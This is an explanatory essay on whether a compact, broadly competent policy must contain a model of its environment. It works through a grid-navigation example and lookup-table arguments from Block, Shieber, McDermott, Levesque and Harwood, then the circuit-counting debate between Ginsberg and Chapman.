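# Does a compact, competent policy have to contain a model of its world? Arguments from size, compression and generalization

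## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

In the study of decision-making and machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far, and its current goal if it has one, to an action. Thermostats and chess programs both follow policies. Some policies do well across an enormous range of situations, and researchers have long disagreed about what such a policy must contain. One family of arguments starts from size. According to these arguments, a policy that acts well in far more situations than it can store individually must exploit some order among them. That order comes from the environment, so the policy must contain a model of the environment, and perhaps uses it to look ahead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, contrast this with Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent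 behaviour can emerge without internal representations of it.

### Policies, goals and lookup tables

Richens and colleagues define a policy precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Their environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Adding a reward makes this a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step. The policy takes the history of states and actions, together with a goal, and returns an action. They build complex goals by combining simple ones, such as reaching a given state, in sequence or as alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair of many steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. They define competence relative to the best possible performance,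 so a policy with failure rate δ achieves each goal with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve.

That definition doesn't specify how the policy arrives at its action. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrate the difference between what a system does and how it does it with the square-root key on a calculator. An engineer could store the correct answers in a vast table or write a short program that computes them by Newton's method, and the user would see the same digits either way.

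A lookup table is a policy stored as one separate entry per situation, with nothing shared between entries. Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, counts a program as a table if it stores a representation of each input-output pair and searches the list for the right one. The entries may be in a compressed code, since each input still has its own identifiable row. A program that reduces a number to its last digit and then looks up one of ten stored answers is not a lookup table, because many inputs share a row. A finite table doesn't specify what to do in unlisted situations, so Winter Cross (2026), in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, adds a single default action for all of them.

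Breadth is the number and variety of situations, goals or environments in which a policy does well. Broad policies are hard to store as tables because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. An agent that receives one of two possible observations at each step has 2^100 possible observation sequences after a hundred steps, or about 1.3 × 10^30. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* gives a simpler example from arithmetic. A table of sums for pairs of ten-digit numbers needs 10^20 entries, while instructions for adding digit by digit fit in a few lines.

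### A grid with walls

Most of the argument can be illustrated with a policy that navigates a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Walls separate some neighbouring cells, but every cell can be reached from every other. At each step the policy observes its current cell, receives a goal, which can be any cell, and moves north, south, east or west. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. A move is right if it is the first step of a shortest route to the goal. The walls never change and the policy never observes them directly, so any information about them it uses to choose a move must already be inside the policy.

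A table for this task has one entry for each pair of position and goal, which makes 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, entries. Each entry needs two bits to name one of four actions, so the table takes 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. Walls can stand in only 19,800 places, since each of the 100 rows and 100 columns has 99 borders between neighbouring cells. One bit for each place records the entire layout in under 2.5 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the table's size.

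Those 19,800 bits and the rule for how moves work together form a world model, which is information sufficient to predict the result of each action in each state. Richens and colleagues define the term as an estimate of the transition probabilities with error below some bound ε, and they distinguish it from a representation of the current state alone. In the grid, a network whose internal activity encodes "row 12, column 40" represents the state, but it has part of a world model only if it also encodes that a step east from there runs into a wall.

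A planner is a procedure that uses a world model to compare possible courses of action. In the grid, it might search outward from the goal, cell by cell through the open borders, until it reaches the current position. A consulted model is a world model that a policy queries, as this planner does, about hypothetical actions or states while choosing what to do. A compressed regularity is a short rule that links situations directly to good actions without predicting their consequences. If the grid had no walls, one such rule would solve the whole task and replace 100 million table entries: move east or west until the column matches the goal's, then north or south until the row does.

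The definition of a world model concerns information, regardless of whether or how the policy uses it. Extraction means reconstructing facts about the environment from the choices of a policy known to be competent. It might therefore recover many of the walls from a policy that never uses a list of them.

### Three measures of size

"Compact" can refer to at least three quantities, and an argument that is sound for one of them may fail for another.

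Description length, written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object, however long that program takes to run. Circuit size is the number of gates, or of network units and weights, used to compute each action, so it limits computation per decision as well as storage. Memory size is the number of distinct internal states a policy can be in between observations.

K is a property of a behaviour, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. The 200-million-bit table of shortest-route moves has a small K, because a short program containing the 19,800 wall bits could print it. Showing that a policy is not a table therefore requires the length of the program that is actually running. Harwood's argument relies on this length, for which K is only a lower bound.

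Two ways of building the same grid policy show how far the measures can come apart.

| Measure | Stored table | Wall list plus route search |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the running program | 200 million bits, plus a routine that reads them | 19,800 bits, plus the search routine |
| Circuit size | about 100 million hard-wired entries | up to about 100 million cell updates in the plainest design |
| Memory size | 1 state | 1 state |

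The entry for the search circuit is large because a circuit in this sense has no loops, so it has to lay out every step of the search in hardware. The simplest design marks the goal cell, and each further layer marks every cell one open step from a marked one. If the walls turn the grid into a single winding corridor, the longest route has 9,999 steps, and 9,999 layers of 10,000 cells require roughly 100 million updates. Smaller circuits exist for many layouts, including that corridor, but a program that is ten thousand times shorter does not necessarily have a smaller circuit.

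Chess is a more extreme case. A short program that contained the rules and searched every possible continuation would play perfectly, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. The program's description length is tiny, yet nobody knows of a circuit of feasible size that also plays perfectly.

A small circuit always has a short description, because writing down a circuit of G simple gates takes on the order of G log G bits. So a proof that every good policy for a task needs many bits also rules out very small circuits. But a proof that a short program exists does not show that a small circuit exists.

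Memory size is a separate measure, which counts only what a policy retains from one observation to the next. The grid policy observes its position and goal at every step, so it doesn't need to store anything, and even the full table needs only one internal state. A limit on memory would therefore not exclude the table. The route search needs working space while it computes an action, but that space doesn't count towards memory size. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* describes the opposite case, an environment where the policy must repeat the last number it received. For ten-digit numbers, the policy needs 10^10 internal states, although its program is about one line long.

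### Factored representations

A factored representation describes the world as several variables, each depending directly on only a few others, instead of as a single list of whole-world states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of an office robot whose world has six features. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab have five possible values each, and the other four features are yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, so there are 5 × 5 × 2^4 = 400 states. For the action "move counterclockwise", a table of transition probabilities between these states has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. The factored description needs only 66 numbers, because each feature's next value depends only on its own present value. If the robot also delivers coffee whenever it reaches the office with some, location and coffee begin to affect each other, and the count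 rises to 118.

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty binary variables give 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, so a full transition table for one action has 2^40 entries, about 1.1 trillion. Suppose each variable's next value depends on just three others. Those three can take eight combinations of values, and each combination needs one probability, that of the variable being "on" next. Twenty variables with eight combinations each need 160 probabilities. Recording which three variables each one depends on adds only about 200 bits.

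The figure of 160 assumes that each variable depends on only a few variables and that, given the present state, the variables change independently of one another. If every variable depended on all twenty, the factored description would need about 21 million numbers. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks give an example that violates the independence assumption, in which a robot that loses its coffee may lose its mail at the same moment. The representation then needs an extra link between those two variables.

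*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) describes factored MDPs as a language for representing exponentially large MDPs compactly, and credits the idea to 1995 work by Boutilier and others. *Planning Under Uncertainty* points out that this kind of compactness requires regularities in the domain, and treats a compact solution as a further requirement beyond compact dynamics. Showing that a world has a short description does not show that good behaviour in it can also be described briefly.

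The wall list is a similarly factored description of the grid. Each of its 19,800 facts concerns only movement between two neighbouring cells.

### The argument in six premises

With these terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Broad competence means taking right actions in exponentially many situations.
2. The policy is far smaller than a list of those situations.
3. So the policy is not a lookup table, and it exploits regularities that many situations share.
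4. Those regularities derive from the structure of the environment.
5. So the policy contains a factored representation of the environment.
6. The policy consults that representation when it chooses what to do.

The following sections test these steps, which are of very different kinds. Ruling out a table relies on counting and depends little on what the environment is like. Whether the regularities come from the environment depends largely on how loosely one reads "derive". The last two premises concern what form the information takes inside the policy and how the policy uses it, and counting situations can't settle either by itself.

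The grid shows how the later steps could fail while the earlier ones hold. A policy of one million bits that gets all 100 million pairs right would be far too small to be the table. But neighbouring goals often require the same first move, so the policy might store, for each cell, a rough division of the possible goals into regions, such as those for which it should head east and those for which it should head north. The regions get their shape from the walls, so the regularity comes from the environment. But no entry records where a wall stands, and the policy predicts nothing when it acts. It clearly does not consult the walls, though it is debatable whether it "contains" them in some encoded form.

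An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a competent policy contains a model of its world. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* gives the example of the racing game Mario Kart, where a program that wins may be tracking the other drivers and planning ahead, or may just have good reflexes.

### Altair's formulation

The modern form of the argument belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asked whether systems that steer far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states have an internal world model and a search process. A commenter objected that a black hole fits the literal description of such a system but has neither a world model nor a search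 process.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) tried to bring the question closer to something provable. Altair's working hypothesis is that agent structure consists of a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to select among those outcomes. In the terms above, such an agent has a consulted model.

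The proposal works by filtering. Take a class of policies and a class of environments, run every policy in every environment, and let perf(π, t) be the overall performance of policy π up to time t. Discard all policies that score below some threshold r. Tables survive this, because any well-performing policy could have a table version that behaves identically. So Altair adds a ceiling n on description length, here the length of the policy as written, which leaves the set

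{ π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }.

A table needs a row for every observation sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so tables exceed the ceiling in long runs. A shorter policy with the same behaviour amounts to a compressed version of the table, and Altair asks what structure results from the compression. The ceiling must also be high enough to allow at least one real agent, or no policy that performs well will remain.

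Altair then assumes that agent structure comes in degrees, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for theorem would give a function ε(t, δ, n), where δ is now the shortfall from ideal performance, such that every surviving policy has a degree of structure of at least 1 − ε. Someone who knew how many parameters a trained network has, how long it ran and how well it did could then calculate its minimum degree of agent structure.

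If the environments were all mazes without loops, and only reaching the end counted, the rule "stay against the left wall" would always succeed, yet Altair sees nothing agent-like in it. The class of environments therefore has to be diverse enough that such rules fail, but the post does not specify which class would qualify. It also does not define the measure of performance or the degree of structure. Altair's team, which worked on the problem for a few months at the research programme AI Safety Camp, listed among its open questions what "structure" could mean mathematically and what it could mean for one thing to be a model of another.

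For this reason Altair speaks of a "problem" or an "idea" and says it is not yet a conjecture. Most of the objects are specified only by their inputs and outputs. The research group Dovetail presents Altair's post as its own version of the question, but its page *Agent structure problem* uses the bolder phrase "pre-formal conjecture". Altair's wording is more exact, since a statement with undefined terms has no truth value that a proof could establish. One theorem Altair suggests aiming for is close to the fifth premise. It would show that well-performing policies end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in. Altair also allows that the answer may be no, and that a whole subset of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit without any agent structure.

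## When does a policy's size rule out a lookup table?

The best-known lookup table in philosophy comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which presents it as a counterexample to the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many different exchanges in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

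A variant stores the conversations as a tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say and, below that reply, a branch for each thing the judge might say next. The tree is a policy that can reply to anything the judge might say within the hour.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of and wrote down every clever remark it produces. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible circumstance even though only one of them is intelligent. Block also extends the argument beyond typed messages. An intelligent being could have sense organs that register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a robot's responses to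 everything it might see or feel.

If Block is right, breadth alone never shows that a policy contains a model of anything, and the argument from compactness needs its premise about size. Block considered the objection that his machine is exponentially large. Shieber (2007) recounts in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block amended the definition he was attacking, so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion. Block then pointed out that anyone who accepts the amendment concedes his case, because the new definition refers to something inside the system that no conversation could test.

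### How long a conversation could a machine memorize?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber disputes only that last step. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but uses statistics and physics to argue that a conversation can show that a real machine is not of that kind.

A machine could memorize the answers to a thousand known questions using space proportional to the length of the list. Shieber therefore supposes that the judge draws k sequences of remarks at random from all possible ones, and that the machine responds sensibly to more than 75% of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, its probability of scoring this well would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred sequences and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. So a machine that passes can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible sequences, including ones that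 nobody will ever try on it. If it works by memory, it has stored answers for every sequence it can handle.

The physics sets a limit on that storage. A conversation that carries L bits of information can go in 2^L different ways, so a table with an entry for each needs at least 2^L bits. If the universe can hold C bits, no table can cover conversations longer than log2 C bits. (Asking for only half of the conversations adds a single bit to that limit.)

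For C, Shieber assumes one bit in every cube whose side is the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, because storing information more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. He assumes the universe is no larger than a cube 15 billion light years across, which has a volume of about 10^79 cubic metres. The product is 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. Its base-2 logarithm is a little under 670. English carries about one bit per character, or five per word, so 670 bits come to roughly 140 words. At 200 words a minute, a machine that used the entire universe as its memory would run out of prepared answers in less than a minute.

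The critical length depends on the logarithm of the universe's storage capacity, so errors in estimating that capacity make little difference. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the critical length would rise to about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk. The supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also allows for the time a signal takes to travel to the stored answer and back, since an entry billions of light years away could not be retrieved during the test.

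| Storage available to the machine | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, within reach of one round trip at light speed | 26.9 seconds |
| The same, with capacity limited by surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests | 18.0 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
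| A sphere one mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The last row uses a storage density that engineers might recognize, and it corresponds to about nineteen words.

The assumption of one bit per character already leaves out gibberish, because it measures how unpredictable ordinary English is. The clock times need a small correction, because the table fixes the machine's replies and only the judge's words multiply the entries. If the machine talks for half the time, 40 seconds becomes 80. The random draw of questions matters more, because a machine that had memorized only what judges usually ask would do well with the usual judges. Shieber gives the example of a rigged demonstration, where the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The argument therefore excludes memorization only over the range from which someone actually draws questions at random.

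### A table compiled from a model

Another difficulty is where the table would come from. Block imagines a team of programmers writing it. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) sets out three ground rules for using Block's example.

Under the first, the table must be exhaustive. Block had suggested that a smaller number of trees plus a bag of tricks might be enough to simulate human conversation. McDermott gives an example of such a trick, in which the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive tree needs a separate subtree for Pradeep, Michio and every other name, but a program that stores the name and inserts it when needed can use one subtree for them all. McDermott objects that this is simply programming, and that someone who kept adding tricks until the program could converse would have solved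 the hard problems of artificial intelligence along the way. He also estimates the size of the tree that the tricks would have to shrink. If the judge may type up to 500 characters a turn, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, there are about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages at each turn. With about fifty exchanges in the hour, the tree has more than 10^17,500 nodes.

McDermott next rules out building the table by having people act out all the conversations. An actor playing Aunt Bertha over the line would obviously be cheating. Suppose instead that a crowd of actors works one message ahead, each recording a reply to one thing the judge might type, and the judge receives a recording of whichever reply is needed. The judge is still talking to actors, with a delay. If the crowd works two messages ahead, then three, and finally fifty, only the delay grows, so on McDermott's view Block's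 table is a recording of other people's minds.

McDermott asks readers to leave open whether a computational model of a person could account for everything about the mind except conscious experience. Given that possibility, he shows how to make the table without actors. He starts with a program that has a knowledge base, a store of beliefs such as the name of Aunt Bertha's husband. The program repeatedly reads a message, works out a reply and updates the knowledge base. He then applies the kind of transformations compilers use to speed up programs.

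1. Replace the instruction to read a message with a separate branch for every message the judge could type.
2. Within a branch, the message and the contents of the knowledge base are both known in advance. Run the code that works out the reply now, and put the finished reply in its place.
3. Repeat this for the next message in every branch, until no time is left in the hour.

The result is an enormous list of if-statements that matches Block's table entry for entry. Every step preserves the program's behaviour, and none takes intelligence to carry out. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the program would lose whatever mental states it had at the start. He concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent, and that Block's argument therefore fails.

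That conclusion depends heavily on the absence of a sharp boundary, but a series of small changes can connect two very different things. The construction also supports the opposing view about world models, that a policy can behave competently without containing one. McDermott notes that by the end the program no longer needs its knowledge base, because every effect the beliefs could have had on a reply is already written into some reply. All the answers in the finished table came from a model, and the table behaves exactly as if it used one, even though it no longer does. Similarly, in the grid with walls, someone could run the route search once for every pair of position and goal, store the moves and delete the wall list.

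McDermott also distinguishes the tree from the table. Any program that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, and if it never returns to an earlier one, its possible histories form a tree like Block's. Being able to draw that tree doesn't show that it was stored as a table. Memory size doesn't show this either, since fewer than 60,000 bits are enough to give each of 10^17,500 states its own label. The part of a table program that grows exponentially is whatever selects the next state and the reply, which increases program length and, as later counting arguments make precise, circuit size.

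### From conversations to sums

Conversation is a difficult test case because nobody can define a sensible reply exactly. Hector Levesque uses arithmetic instead in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), which challenges John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a manual. Some critics replied that the person and the manual together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the manual and still not understand Chinese.

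Levesque asks what such a manual would look like, and substitutes a room whose behaviour is easier to analyse. A person who cannot add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and must respond with their sum. One book that would let them do this has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on, twenty levels deep. The person does no arithmetic and only has to find the right page. But the book has (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, and according to 3:AM Magazine's account of the argument, it would have to be larger than the universe.

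The alternative is a short set of instructions for adding column by column, but someone who memorized and followed them would have learned to add. Searle's answer assumes that a book could be small enough to memorize and produce the right behaviour, yet leave its reader having learned nothing. Levesque's example shows that we can't assume such a book exists. It doesn't prove that people would gain understanding from every small book for every task, and addition is a favourable case for the argument because the short method is also what people mean by "adding".

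### A bound for programs of ordinary size

The numbers in these arguments are so large that the details hardly matter. Alfred Harwood calculates how many correct answers from a program of known, modest length are enough to rule out a lookup table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* starts with a table that stores both inputs and outputs, compressed as far as possible.

Let the table have N cells in total, and let item i, which may be an input or an output, occur in n_i of them. The table may replace each item with a codeword of l_i bits, so its cells take up

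Σ n_i l_i bits.

The program has to be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. Any code that allows this obeys the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1.

One can read this as a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on, so only a few items can have short codewords. The smallest table spends the whole budget and gives the shortest codewords to the items that occur most often. To find the exact lengths, Harwood minimizes the total size with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which yields the condition

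n_i = λ ln 2 · 2^(−l_i) for every i.

Adding this up over all items gives N on the left and λ ln 2 on the right, because the terms 2^(−l_i) sum to 1. Substituting N for λ ln 2 gives 2^(−l_i) = n_i / N, so the best length is l_i = log2(N / n_i). The table therefore needs at least

Σ n_i log2(N / n_i) bits.

This bound is N times the entropy of the table's contents. Entropy measures how many bits per item a code needs on average. If the table has m different inputs and m different outputs, then N = 2m, every item occurs once, and the bound is 2m log2(2m).

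Harwood's example is a program of one million bits that seems to append a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. Setting 2m log2(2m) equal to one million gives m ≈ 31,400. A table of that size would hold about 62,800 sixteen-bit codewords and fill the entire program. If the program has answered more than about 31,400 inputs correctly, it isn't a table of this kind. It may still be computing a different function that matches the intended one on every input tried so far.

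The formula also suggests that a tester can exclude a table faster by choosing inputs whose outputs differ, because outputs that recur often have short codewords and take up little room. If a program needs to handle only a few inputs, a table may be the shortest way to write it.

For tables that store both columns, the bound is lower than the size of a real table, because it leaves out the routine that searches the table and the codebook that turns a sixteen-bit codeword back into a string more than a thousand characters long.

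### Tables that do not store their inputs

Inputs take up most of the space in Harwood's table, but many tables don't store them. If the situations are numbered, the program can go straight to row 5,000 for situation 5,000, and the row needs to contain only the action. With m situations and A possible actions, such a table takes about m log2 A bits.

The grid's table stores 100 million moves in only 200 million bits because the program finds each move by its position. If the four moves are equally common, Harwood's formula gives roughly 3.06 billion bits for the same task, because it counts a codeword of about 27.6 bits for each input and one of 3 bits for each move. A policy of one billion bits would fall far below that bound, yet it could still be a lookup table.

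A program can look up answers directly by position only when the situations form a neat sequence. When they are scattered over a vast space, as sentences are, the program can use a hash function, a rule that scrambles each input into a row number. A hash function that gives each of the m listed inputs its own row adds only a few bits per input to the program. It also assigns unlisted inputs to rows, so the program gives them arbitrary answers and needn't report an error.

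A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* raised this case, and Harwood replied that he had assumed the program would return an error, or at least a wrong answer, outside the listed inputs. He added that a program that transforms its input and then consults a table uses a table without being "just" a table. This reply preserves the definition but makes it less useful for the argument about world models, because it lets a hashed table count as more than a table. In Harwood's view, the last-digit program from earlier is more than a table because its first step reflects something about the function. A hash function reflects nothing about the task, since it would scramble the inputs in the same way whatever the right answers were. A hashed table therefore contains no more of a world model than an ordinary one, and the size threshold should be low enough to exclude both.

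That lower threshold is m log2 A bits, and it holds for programs of every design. There are A^m ways to assign one of A actions to each of m situations, but fewer than 2^b programs shorter than b bits. When b equals m log2 A, there are fewer of these programs than assignments, so most assignments have no program shorter than the plain list of answers. A policy below this threshold can be right in all m situations only if the right answers follow some pattern.

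If half the correct answers are yes and half are no, Harwood's formula would exclude a million-bit table after about 53,500 correct responses, but a table addressed by position could give almost a million. Applying either threshold to a neural network also requires knowing how much its weights can memorize, which researchers have measured by experiment. Another approach is to fix the policy's size and let the environment grow until no table could fit within that size.

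### Programs that compute a little and then look up

Many designs fall between the full table and pure calculation, as Levesque's sums illustrate. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their total, so a reader who sorted them first could use a book with about 4 × 10^181 entries. That book is smaller by a factor of more than 10^18, but still far too large to exist. A reader who adds one column at a time and carries needs a table of only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Children learn to add in roughly this way, and it involves looking up a remembered result at every step.

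So ruling out a large table doesn't rule out small tables inside the program. The commenter who brought up hashing proposed counting the different outputs, since a program that takes its answers from a table needs at least one entry for each. Harwood agreed that a size limit can rule out tables altogether only if it leaves no room for that many entries. For a grid policy with four moves, the minimum is four entries, which no realistic size limit could exclude.

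Another commenter described a program that can check an answer but has no method for finding one, so it tries every possible answer until one passes. Harwood responded that the program must already have calculated the right answer to check whether y matches it. The commenter rightly objected that this is true of some functions but not all. For example, a program can check whether a number solves an equation by substituting it, without being able to solve the equation. Such a program may be very short, and it is neither a lookup table nor a direct calculation. It is closer to a planner, which also generates and tests candidates, and its size in bits would not distinguish it from a program that calculates the answer directly.

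One commenter doubted that the distinction between calculating a function and looking it up in a table matters much. The commenter argued that, for most purposes, calculating a function is a very good way to compress its table, and that nearly all real programs do some of both. On this view, the useful question is which algorithm a program runs. Harwood cares about the distinction because two programs can give the same outputs for every input in some large domain and different outputs outside it. He accepted that if a table covers every input that could ever occur, there is little interesting difference between it and a calculation. By the end, he thought that he and the commenter had no substantive disagreement.

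### Does it matter that the table could not exist?

Block can reply that he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the judge says. A single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if the machine it describes is too large to fit in the universe. Block also speculated that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. But he grants Block's main point, that the Turing test is not logically sufficient for intelligence, and claims only that it can provide overwhelming evidence against memorization given very weak physical assumptions.

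The size argument undermines a different use of the table, as a rival explanation of how a program actually performed. If a program has done well on a long and unpredictable test, the calculations rule out a sceptic's suggestion that it is only looking up its answers. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, make a similar distinction. On their reading, Turing's claim that a machine which does well at his game thinks was about the actual world, and the table would be a counterexample only if he had meant the claim to hold in all possible worlds. McDermott says that he doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make, but they make a considerable one here, because a policy that somebody has trained or written exists in the actual world and has a definite size.

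The third premise of the compactness argument, that the policy is not a lookup table and exploits regularities, is about compact policies. Block's machine is a huge lookup table, so its conceivability doesn't refute the premise. Block's example does show that broad competence alone, without a limit on size, doesn't imply a world model.

Once a policy is below m log2 A bits, some part of it must serve more than one situation, but that part can be very simple. If 99 answers in every 100 are "east", a program can store the answers in about 0.08 bits each by recording where the exceptions fall. If the walls in one half of the grid mirror those in the other, a policy can store moves for half of the pairs of position and goal and reflect them to get the rest. It would be half the size of the full table and always right, without recording any walls. A policy that contained the wall list and searched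 for routes would also fall below the threshold, so being below it is no reason to expect one of these designs over another.

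## Does a simple environment guarantee a compact good policy?

A compact policy can always be right only if the right answers follow a pattern, and people often expect an orderly environment to produce one. If size means description length, an environment generated by a few rules does guarantee a compact good policy, because a short program can contain those rules and a planner that works through their consequences. For circuit size, such an environment sometimes has no compact good policy, even when the policy only has to be roughly as good as the best one.

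### Counting policies and counting circuits

In the late 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about whether a robot should plan while it acts or work out its responses beforehand. Marcel Schoppers had proposed "universal plans", which assign an action to every situation the robot might meet, so it only has to read its sensors and look up the action. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg replied with a counting argument that such a plan would usually be too large to build.

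Suppose the robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a switches that each start one action. If the sensors are independent, there are 2^n situations. In each one the plan can set the switches in 2^a ways, so there are

(2^a)^(2^n) possible plans.

Now take a circuit of g gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, because each of the four possible input combinations can produce a 0 or a 1. The gates have 2g inputs between them, and each of these inputs and each of the a switches must be connected to one of the g gates or n sensors. That allows at most

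16^g (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.

With 20 sensors and a single switch, the robot only has to decide whether to act, yet there are 2^1,048,576 possible plans. There are not as many circuits as plans until circuits reach about 31,000 gates. Nearly all plans need about that many, since the circuits with 30,900 gates or fewer could cover at most one plan in 2^3,000. With 40 sensors, nearly all plans need about 15 billion gates. Ginsberg says the number of gates grows on the order of 2^n, where n is the number of sensors. The formula is closer to 2^n divided by 2n, which still nearly doubles with each added sensor.

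This is the earlier storage threshold, counted in gates. Specifying one of the 31,000 gates takes about 34 bits, four for its type and fifteen for each of its two connections. All the gates together take just over a million bits, or one for each situation. Treating similar actions as the same doesn't help much either, because a robot with one switch has only two actions to begin with.

The counting argument covers arbitrary plans, almost all of which respond to each situation as if at random. It gives a much weaker bound when the environment is simple. For all possible policies in the 100-by-100 grid, the formula gives a lower bound of about 4 million gates. But the grid has at most 2^19,800 wall layouts, and each has only one shortest-route policy once a rule breaks ties between equally short routes. For so few policies, counting can't show that any of them needs more than about 850 gates.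 Some layouts may need far more, but proving that would take a different kind of argument.

Ginsberg recognized that the plans a robot needs might be much smaller than average, but he argued that Schoppers had yet to defend this claim, and he gave reasons to doubt it. In chess, shifting one piece by a single square can completely change the right move. Schoppers had used the example of a baby who keeps knocking over the robot's blocks. Ginsberg pointed out that a sensible person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and that the choice might depend on whose baby it is.

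A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so the count seems to rule out planners too. Ginsberg raised this difficulty himself and answered that people do solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", and that programs might do the same as long as the environment behaves predictably. His answer relies on the kind of order he had criticized Schoppers for assuming.

### Stacking blocks with 152 gates

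Chapman (1989) replied to Ginsberg in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Ginsberg had classed Pengi, a system Chapman built with Philip Agre, as an approximate universal plan. Chapman observed that Ginsberg's count does not depend on the inputs being sensor readings or the outputs being actions. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, because the work grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and that business data processing is impossible too. Real tasks have a structure that makes them far easier to compute than arbitrary functions.

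Chapman illustrated this with one of Ginsberg's own examples, in which a robot must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 9! (362,880) ways. He spent a day writing a program called Blockhead (unrelated to Ned Block's conversation machine) and ran it on a problem with 45 blocks. Blockhead acts correctly in all of the about 10^56 arrangements of these blocks, using a decision circuit with 152 gates.

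Blockhead copies an existing stack. Its visual system maintains a few markers, which are pointers to places in the image, and the circuit can tell it to move a marker by a block's height, jump to the next object or find a block with a given letter. To copy a stack, Blockhead repeats a short routine:

1. Mark the bottom block of the stack to be copied and read its letter.
2. Find a block elsewhere with the same letter.
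3. Move a second marker to the top of the pile above that block, and put blocks from the pile on the table one by one until the wanted block is clear.
4. Place the block on the new stack, move the first marker up by one block and start again, stopping when the marker reaches empty space.

According to Chapman, Blockhead has no world model and doesn't need one, because nearly everything in such a model would be irrelevant to its task. For example, it doesn't matter which blocks are in the pile, since they all go on the table. Blockhead uses a compressed regularity and keeps its place with a few markers, never predicting what an action will lead to. It is therefore an early counterexample to the claim that compact, broadly competent policies must consult a model.

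The 152 gates are only part of the policy, which also relies on a visual system. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem worked only because its designer, Nils Nilsson, added special sensors, including one that reported which block to move first. Chapman's visual operations are much more general, but finding a letter anywhere in a scene would take many gates. Blockhead's visual system avoided most of this work by reading the blocks' positions directly from the simulator. Still, the circuitry needed for this search grows only modestly with the number of blocks, so 45 blocks would require far fewer than 10^56 gates.

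Chapman also objected that the count ignores memory. He cited work by John Tsotsos on vision, in which a system without memory or restrictions on its inputs needs exponentially large circuits, but with a little memory the size needed grows only linearly with the number of pixels. A policy can therefore meet a limit on circuit size much more easily if it can retain something between observations.

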